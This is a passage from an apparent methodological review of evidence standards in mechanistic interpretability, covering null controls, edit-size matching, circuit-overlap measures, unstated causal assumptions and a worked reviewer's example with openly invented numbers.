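| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.941 | −0.0006 (−0.0013 to 0.0001) | 0.0005 (0.0002 to 0.0008) |

Eftekharizadeh compared each effect with two nulls. One used random directions that matched the geometry of the activations, so they tended to lie where the activations vary most. The other randomly relabelled the options in each training question, then fitted and applied directions by the original procedure. An effect passed if its confidence interval excluded zero, the upper confidence limit for the share of it that the null reproduced was below half, and the null's own effect was small. The last condition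 was always met.

Erasing the real direction in Llama-3.2-3B had an effect of 0.0028, the largest in the study. Over three sets of random draws, the geometry-matched directions had average effects between −0.0010 and −0.0003, and the real direction's effect was clearly larger each time. A paper with only this control could have reported that the model's explanations use the cue.

The directions fitted to scrambled labels had effects between 0.0017 and 0.0022, or 61% to 76% of the real effect. The real effect exceeded theirs by 0.0007 to 0.0011, and the confidence interval for this difference excluded zero in two of the three sets. So some of the effect may still depend on the cue's identity, but too little to pass. Even the full effect was only 0.28% of the effect of switching the cue.

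All three signatures initially looked positive because each contained a generic component. These components had different causes, but each favourable statistic could easily have appeared in a model whose explanations ignore the cue. Suppose each favourable result has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. Even if the three results are conditionally independent, their joint likelihood ratio is only (0.9/0.8)³ ≈ 1.42, which would raise a prior of 0.2 to 0.26.

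### Edits of different sizes

Edits can differ in size even when the directions being compared have equal length. In the toy network, the activation for "apple" is (3, 3). Erasing along (0, 1) changes it by 3 units, erasing along (1, 1)/√2 changes it by 4.2, and erasing along (1, −1)/√2 leaves it unchanged, although all three directions have length 1.

Eftekharizadeh therefore measured how large the edits each intervention actually made were. For erasure in Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled-label edits were typically 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the real ones, so a difference in size doesn't explain why the real direction failed. The geometry-matched edits were about 1.9 times as large as the real ones and still didn't reproduce the effect.

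The measurements matter most for Llama-3.2-1B, the only model to pass. Replacing the component along the real direction gave an effect of 0.00047, and the scrambled-label null reproduced only 16% to 23% of it. But the scrambled-label edits were 36% to 39% as large as the real ones, and the geometry-matched edits were 8% to 9% as large. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, scrambled-label edits as large as the real ones would have reproduced roughly 40% to 65% of the effect, so the model might not have passed. The imbalance is hard to avoid because the two runs differ a lot along any direction that captures the difference between the two cues.

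The test may have been passed because the explanation is sensitive to whether the expert disagrees with the answer, not to which option the expert named. The answer stays fixed at X, so switching the cue from X to Y changes both. Erasing the same direction had no clear effect in this model, although it seemed to have one on an earlier set of questions.

Other researchers match the size of edits in advance. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds each control ablation by adding other features in random order until it removes about as much as the test ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block of an image model with other disturbances of the same size at the same place. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's norm, which varies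 between models.

Equally large edits can still disrupt a model to different degrees. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore adjusts each direction's strength until all of them change the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. It measures this change with KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ.

### What passing and failing mean

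According to Eftekharizadeh, a signature that passes its control makes the claim more credible but doesn't establish it, as the result for Llama-3.2-1B shows. If the signature fails, the claim is "not established", which is a much weaker conclusion than that it is false.

There are reasons to be cautious about the failures here. The erasing and replacing tests edited a single token position at layer 2 or 3 but left the cue in the prompt, so later layers could still have read it directly. The edits were also made at the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, which may not be where it affects the explanation. And for questions where the model had originally resisted the cue, the model was prompted to justify an answer it hadn't chosen.

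A test's failure to find an effect is more informative when the same test has found an effect known to be real. Luo and colleagues checked that their test could do this by using a direction for continuing English text in French, which passed all their controls in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They also recommend testing directions with a known alignment to the real one and reporting how closely aligned a direction must be for the test to detect it. Eftekharizadeh confirmed that a deliberately large edit could change the explanation, but that doesn't show that the test could detect a realistic influence. Erasing the same directions while the model chooses its answer would be a useful check, since the answer is known to depend on the cue.

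The study is also a single preprint, and its four models have between about 1 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models may explain themselves differently. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. The success rate of these edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Such edits are a different kind of explanation, but the trend is a reason not to extend Eftekharizadeh's results to the largest models.

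### Whether the null is too strict

A null built from scrambled labels can hide a real effect if the scrambled directions resemble the real one. Luo and colleagues measured this resemblance for a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They made the direction by averaging the activation differences between paired prompts. For the null, they reversed each pair's labels at random and averaged again to produce 320 scrambled directions.

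The real direction had an effect of 4.23, and four of the scrambled directions had larger effects. Those four had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the real direction, and a quarter of all the scrambled directions had cosines above 0.5, so the control was partly comparing the real direction with near copies of itself. Ordinary random directions had cosines close to zero, and none of 320 matched the real effect.

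Reversing about half the pairs makes most of the average cancel out, but rescaling the result to full length undoes the shrinkage. What remains is a random mixture of the pair differences. If those differences all point roughly the same way, the mixture will point roughly that way too, or in the opposite direction. Luo and colleagues give an approximate formula for how widely the cosines spread around zero:

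standard deviation of the cosine ≈ √(mean of (d·u)² / mean of d·d)

Here d is the difference for one pair and u is the real direction, scaled to length 1. The formula gives 0.61 in this case, close to the measured 0.58. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more pairs won't solve the problem.

In the toy network, with the noise levels used earlier, the formula gives 0.997 for pairs of one vowel noun and one consonant noun. Nearly every scrambled direction therefore points almost exactly along the mean-difference direction or opposite to it. Erasing a direction v has the same effect as erasing −v, because h − (h·v)v is the same for both. The excess would therefore be close to zero, even though the network depends on what the mean-difference direction contains.

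Something similar could have happened in Llama-3.2-3B. Eftekharizadeh relabelled the options instead of reversing pairs, but each scrambled direction was still a mixture of differences between activations for different cues. There were at most seven options, so the fitted directions span at most six dimensions. These dimensions encode which option the cue named, and the R² of 0.955 implies that the activation differences lie almost entirely within them. A random direction in six dimensions has an average squared cosine of 1/6 with any other direction in those dimensions, compared with almost zero in the full space.

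So erasing a scrambled direction may have removed real information about the cue. The 61% to 76% could mean that most of the effect is generic, or that the real and scrambled edits removed some of the same information. Larger, geometry-matched edits did not reproduce the effect, which fits the second explanation. Eftekharizadeh does not report the cosines that would help decide between the two explanations.

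With steering, the sign of the direction matters, so scrambled directions push behaviour both ways and their effects tend to cancel. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared 109 steering interventions on four models with random and scrambled directions. The real directions changed the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, and the scrambled ones by only 0.001. But the scrambled effects varied widely. With 20 null directions for each intervention, the real effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random directions in 96% of cases, but that of the scrambled directions in only 72%. The average real effect can therefore be far larger than the average null effect even when many individual interventions are hard to distinguish from their nulls.

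A scrambled-label test is still valid when the scrambled directions resemble the real one. If the labels made no difference, the real direction would be like any scrambled one and would rarely rank as high as fifth out of 321, as it did for Luo and colleagues. That rank gives a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016, which narrowly missed their strict threshold of 0.01. Requiring the null to reproduce less than half the effect is a different test and often harder to pass, since a scrambled direction that partly matches the real one can reproduce most of its effect. For Llama-3.2-3B, ranking the real direction's effect among those of several hundred scrambled directions, and reporting their cosines with the real one, would show much more clearly whether 0.0028 is unusual.

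## What is asked before signatures are counted

A researcher who reports several signatures could run all the checks described so far, but no conference is known to require them. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks its 2026 reviewers whether a paper's claims are "well supported" and its methods appropriate, but its guidelines contain no rule about whether separate pieces of evidence must be independent. Such a rule elsewhere would be surprising, because the field has no widely enforced standard for auditing experiments of any kind, according to a position paper in the ACL proceedings (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different for a direct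 comparison.

What reviewers demand in practice is harder to establish. The proposals below describe what some researchers would like reviewers to ask, but none surveys actual reviews. Bai (2026) argues that peer review has mostly judged a paper's narrative, although nobody can fully assess empirical work without its code and data.

Reviewers might also disagree about how much testing is enough. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two annotators judged whether proposed experiments fully tested a hypothesis about a mechanism. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes/no measure of task accuracy, their kappa was 0.96.

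### Six families of evidence

The most detailed proposal comes from Mechanistic Validity, a website with a framework for judging claims that a particular component of a model carries out a particular computation. The site lists no authors and the framework does not appear to exist as a paper, so it counts as an unreviewed proposal. Its overview, last updated on 16 May 2026, has about 27 criteria.

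For agreement between methods, the framework relies on a classification in Mechanistic Validity's *Evidence Families*.

| Family | Evidence | A main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Changes in behaviour after an intervention | Other components may compensate |
| Structural | Properties of the weights, without running any input | The network may never use what the weights allow |
| Representational | Information in the activations and its geometry | The network may ignore the information |
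| Behavioural | Outputs of the model or of an isolated circuit | Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs |
| Information-theoretic | The amount of information about a variable | It is hard to estimate, and doesn't show use |
| Measurement-theoretic | The reliability of the other measurements | A reliable method can measure the wrong thing |

Methods in one family tend to fail together. If a backup component takes over after an ablation, it may also distort the results of a second ablation method, but it can't affect an analysis of the weights, which doesn't involve running the network.

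Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* requires a claim about a circuit to be supported by at least two methods from different families, so two variants of ablation are not enough. The methods must also identify similar sets of components. The framework measures this with Jaccard overlap, the number of components that both methods identify divided by the number that at least one identifies. It suggests a threshold of 0.5 for circuits of up to 20 components.

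The framework's own example fails this test. One method looked for a subject–verb agreement circuit in the weights, and another used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of patching individual connections. The two circuits had almost no overlap. Mechanistic Validity offers three explanations: one method may be flawed, the methods may detect different real properties, or "subject–verb agreement circuit" may be too vague a description. It requires researchers to report the disagreement, not just the circuit they prefer. That is a good rule, since readers who see only the preferred circuit can't tell that the methods disagreed.

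### What the family rule misses

Signatures from different families can still be wrong for the same reason if they share data. In the toy network, a representational result and a causal one both seemed to support the false first-letter claim because both came from tests on ordinary nouns. Structural evidence can have the same problem. If researchers trained a classifier to recognise important heads from their weights, using labels from activation patching, the classifier would reproduce patching's mistakes.

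The rule can also exclude good evidence. For example, a second probe that passes on "hour" and "university" is in the same family as the first, but it rules out the explanation based on letters.

The classification also has gaps. One experiment can count as both representational and causal if it finds a direction and then intervenes on it. Measurement-theoretic evidence is also a family, so an ablation and a check that its result is stable under resampling would satisfy the rule on a literal reading. The rule demands different families, but *Criterion C5* also says that any two methods from different rows of its table will do, and two of those rows are causal.

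Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sets a stricter version, requiring methods with no failure modes in common. It names induction heads as the strongest candidate for this level of support. That seems fair for the claim that some heads find and copy earlier text. It seems less so for Olsson and colleagues' larger claim about in-context learning, because the arguments from timing and from changed architecture depend on the same training event, and later ablations pointed to other heads.

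The overlap threshold needs a comparison with chance. Two circuits of ten heads each must share seven to pass, since sharing six gives 6/14, or 0.43. In a model with 144 heads, two random sets of ten share fewer than one on average, so a pass is unlikely to happen by chance. But if a method chooses 20 components from only 30 candidates, two random choices share about 13, which gives an overlap of about 0.5. Differences in size can also make closely related circuits fail. A circuit of five heads that lies entirely inside a circuit of 20 has an overlap of only 0.25.

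The result can even depend on how the software breaks ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The two models' top ten attention heads overlapped strongly when Sheng and Fu used a fixed rule to choose among heads with equal scores, but much less when they chose at random. Groups of connections in the same circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance.

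Suppose 40 heads tie for first place in each of two models, and they are the same 40. Software that takes the first ten on the list will give a perfect Jaccard overlap of 1. If ten of the 40 were chosen at random in each model, the two sets would share 2.5 heads on average, for an overlap of about 0.14. The two circuits found by the software would be correlated by construction, because both depend on the same numbering of the heads.

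### Assumptions that nobody states

Signatures can also share an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for the data to single out one causal explanation. Activation patching, for example, requires that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. A large effect on the output doesn't show that this condition holds. Lin and Liu (2026) audited how often papers state such assumptions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*.

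Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known papers, coded by one person. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers used a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, to support a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed. Three did so partially. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, treated the validation score and the claim's assumptions separately.

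In an extension to 30 papers, two people coded each paper independently. Again, no paper received credit for a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted a validation score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Agreement between the coders (kappa) was 0.43 on whether a paper made this substitution and 0.26 on how fully it disclosed its assumptions.

The extension adds almost no evidence for the absence of dedicated sections, which Lin and Liu call the robust finding. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found a section in the main text. One of the researchers later re-coded 20 of the same 30 papers and reproduced the zero "exactly", but that result was guaranteed because the re-coding also used abstracts. The evidence about dedicated sections comes from the first ten papers. Lin and Liu chose those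 deliberately, so they can't give a rate for the whole field.

Their recommendation doesn't depend on the rate. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They ask three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, to add this to their submission checklists. Listing assumptions would make signatures easier to count. If a patching result and an ablation result both assume that no dormant pathway takes over, a reader could see from the lists that one failure would undermine both.

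### Evidence for a weaker claim

Joshi and colleagues first ask how strong the claim is, using a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung concerns association, such as whether an activation predicts refusal. The middle rung concerns intervention, such as whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The top rung concerns counterfactuals, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered. Evidence on one rung does not by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

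In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of each method with the rung that the claim's wording suggested. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, such as patching results described with "encodes" or "the circuit". They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable. The estimate of about half depends on how they translated ordinary verbs into rungs.

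Twenty probes can't replace one intervention as evidence that a network uses a variable. They still provide a little evidence, because a network can't use information it doesn't have. Suppose a probe succeeds with probability 0.95 if the network uses the variable and 0.7 if it doesn't. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 1.36 in favour of use. More probes of the same activations mostly confirm that the information is present, so they add hardly any evidence of use.

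A probe tests whether information is present in a model, while an ablation tests whether the model uses it. Even when both appear in the same paper, they support different claims, so a successful probe can't make up for a flawed ablation.

Patching can show that changing certain components is sufficient to shift the model's behaviour, but not that those components are necessary or the only ones that would work. Two methods could therefore find circuits that don't overlap but can each change the behaviour. This is one way the framework's two subject–verb circuits could both be real.

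### One model, thousands of analyses

Researchers can directly measure how much a circuit depends on their settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) does this for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence that mentions two people. Mahale varied seven choices, including the circuit-finding method, the kind of ablation and the measure of success. Every option came from a published implementation. Before the main run, Mahale registered the analysis plan and wrote two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

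One of the seven methods for finding circuits crashed on every attempt. The other six gave 15,840 specifications, each a complete set of choices. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the registered threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and how many components it depended on.

In 73.2% of pairs of specifications, the two led to different statements. The most common statement, which 41.1% of specifications led to, named early layers and a large circuit. The second most common, at 28.5%, named late layers and a small circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges (the connections between components).

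Much of this disagreement reflects differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can't have a Jaccard overlap above 0.001 with a 10,000-edge circuit, even if the larger one contains it. By the sizes Mahale reports, the larger circuit was at least 25 times as large as the smaller in 47% of pairs. The overlap in those pairs could not have exceeded 0.04, whichever edges the methods selected. The low median is therefore weak evidence that the methods find unrelated mechanisms.

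Mahale reports that circuit size distorts several of the other results and gives comparisons that hold it fixed. Between circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The search evidently finds something real, but a second analyst with equally reasonable settings would still often reach a different conclusion.

One reply is that different circuits may do the same job, and Mahale cites work that found this. The test was whether two circuits get the same examples right. Kappa was 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every size. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, which left little for them to agree on, but agreement was just as poor among larger, more accurate circuits.

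No single choice explained the disagreement. Fixing the measure of success helped most, but 59.4% of pairs still conflicted. Fixing the random seed, which selected the prompts, lowered the share of conflicting pairs by only 0.1 percentage points, so repeating an analysis with new seeds would do little to expose the problem. Two teams that use a program's default settings may also agree only because they share those settings.

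Mahale proposes accepting a claim as formal evidence only if a large enough share of defensible specifications support it. The leading statement had 41.1% support, but even the most lenient standard in the study required 80%. The study covers only one model and one task, and a planned replication on a second model had not been run when the paper appeared.

### Five questions for a reviewer

These proposals, together with the checks from earlier sections, suggest five questions.

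1. **What did the researchers select on?** If they chose a layer, direction or set of components because it scored well on one signature, the other signatures may have come with it. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* adds that researchers should define what they are looking for independently of the components that the search returns.
2. **What do the signatures share?** The answer should cover data, labels, layers, settings, judges and assumptions. If the signatures give a score for every example, their within-class correlations should be reported as well.
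3. **Which rival explanation does each signature exclude?** A signature that every serious rival also predicts adds little. Eftekharizadeh paired each of three kinds of evidence with its own rival and its own control, because a control that suits one kind may not test another.
4. **What survives removal and matched nulls?** The reviewer needs the size of the remaining effect and its uncertainty, along with evidence that the control was able to detect a real effect.
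5. **What did the researchers fix in advance?** This includes predictions, thresholds, test sets and the rule for stopping.

The last question should be applied flexibly. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, then check it on models they haven't examined. But interpretability researchers often look at results, adjust the test set and search for counterexamples, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out. That paper proposes statistical methods that remain valid when researchers choose their next test based on earlier results or stop once the evidence is strong enough. These methods guard against chance findings, but they can't reveal that a direction tracks the wrong variable.

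### Counting four signatures

Suppose a paper claims that a language model has an internal state of doubt about its answers, and that this state makes it hedge. The researchers labelled 500 obscure trivia questions "doubt" and 500 familiar ones "no doubt". They report four signatures of the state from layer 22 of a 40-layer model. All the numbers are invented.

| Signature | Reported result |
| --- | --- |
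| Logistic-regression probe | AUROC of 0.97 on held-out trivia questions |
| Mean-difference probe | AUROC of 0.96 on the same questions |
| Steering | Adding the mean-difference direction raises the share of hedged answers from 12% to 41% |
| Answer changes | On 300 arithmetic problems, the logistic probe's score correlates at 0.45 with how often the model changes its answer when asked again |

The probes are representational evidence, steering is causal, and answer changes are at least partly behavioural. The paper therefore easily satisfies the rule about different families.

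**Selection.** The researchers chose layer 22 because steering worked best there, then measured the steering effect on the same questions they had used to choose it. On fresh questions, steering raises hedging to only 32%. This effect is smaller than reported, but all four signatures remain.

The two probes use the same questions, labels and activations, and their scores correlate at 0.9 within each class. By the averaging formula, they are equivalent to 2/1.9 = 1.05 independent signatures, so the reviewer counts them as one. The answer-change result also uses the logistic probe, but it comes from new data, and the probe's training does not determine how often the model will change its answers to arithmetic problems. The reviewer therefore counts that result separately, which leaves three signatures.

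Obscure trivia questions contain unusual names, so the probes may detect rare words rather than doubt. Both explanations predict high accuracy on trivia equally strongly, so the trivia result can't help to choose between them. The reviewer keeps that result as a description of where the direction came from, but stops counting it as a test of whether the probes detect doubt.

Arithmetic problems contain no rare names, so the rare-word account gives no reason to expect the correlation with answer changes. But long problems might raise the probe's score and also make the model less consistent. If problem length correlates at 0.4 with the score and 0.5 with answer changes, the partial correlation is

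(0.45 − 0.4 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.4²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.31

Length explains part of the result but not all of it. Steering and answer changes remain.

The reviewer asks for a comparison with directions fitted to scrambled labels, applied at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the real direction does. Steering with the scrambled directions raises hedging to 27%, compared with 32% for the real one, a difference of 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1 to 11). The scrambled directions have low cosines with the real direction, so they aren't near copies of it. Steering with the real direction may still have a small specific effect, but the reviewer can't count it yet.

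The researchers also erase word frequency from the activations and retrain the logistic probe. Its AUROC on trivia falls to 0.64, while the correlation with answer changes hardly moves, from 0.45 to 0.43. The original probe may still have detected more than word frequency on trivia, because a model is probably more uncertain about obscure names, and the erasure could have removed some of that signal. The arithmetic result is easier to interpret because it survives the erasure.

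**Fixed in advance.** The researchers admit they compared the probe's score with six behaviours and reported only answer changes. With 300 problems, the largest of six chance correlations would rarely exceed 0.16, so luck doesn't explain the reported correlation of 0.45. The reviewer should still ask for the other five results. For example, if the score failed to predict the model's stated confidence, that would be some evidence against the doubt account.

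The one separate test that remains supports the claim that the activations contain something related to unstable answers, which could be doubt or the difficulty of the problem. There is no evidence yet that this state makes the model hedge.

Suppose each of four signatures has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the prior is 0.2. Treating the signatures as independent raises the probability to 0.98, while counting them as one raises it to 0.50. Even the lower figure applies only to the claim that the state is present.

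### The cost for exploratory work

Researchers could reasonably object that nobody would publish an early finding if it had to pass all these checks. Barez and colleagues propose a five-part evaluation of interpretability methods, but they concede that carrying out all of it would take a lot of resources, perhaps too many for large studies, and that thresholds for success may have little theoretical basis.

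Much of what a reviewer needs takes little work to provide. Researchers can explain in a paragraph how they chose the layer, which data the signatures share and how many behaviours they tried. They can calculate a within-class correlation from scores they already have. In the invented paper, these steps would have revealed the inflated steering effect, the near-duplicate probes and the five missing results. Matched nulls, new datasets and repeated analyses take more work. Mahale says that measuring a claim's stability takes little work compared with the sweep that produced the circuits, but that doesn't help a team that hasn't run a sweep, and Mahale's study needed 1,320 separate circuit searches. A small team could instead vary the measure of success, which mattered most in Mahale's results, and report whether the conclusion changes.

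Exploratory papers can also claim less. In the framework's *Verdicts*, the lowest level of support requires a defined object of study, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement, but not causal evidence. NeurIPS has a category for novel ideas that are too broad for one paper to validate, though it still expects strong support for the claims the paper makes. The invented paper could report a direction that separates obscure from familiar questions and predicts unstable answers to arithmetic problems, without using the word "doubt" or making the claim about hedging.

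A rigid checklist has drawbacks besides the computing time it takes. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set only minimal requirements, so that researchers keep flexibility in other respects. They also warn against treating any standard as the definitive test of a study, because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Lin and Liu recognise a related risk, that authors may fill a compulsory section with boilerplate. Strict checks can also reject true claims. If a true claim has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent checks, it passes all four only 41% of the time. Reviewers would therefore do better to use the answers to decide how much weight to give each signature than to reject every paper that fails a check.
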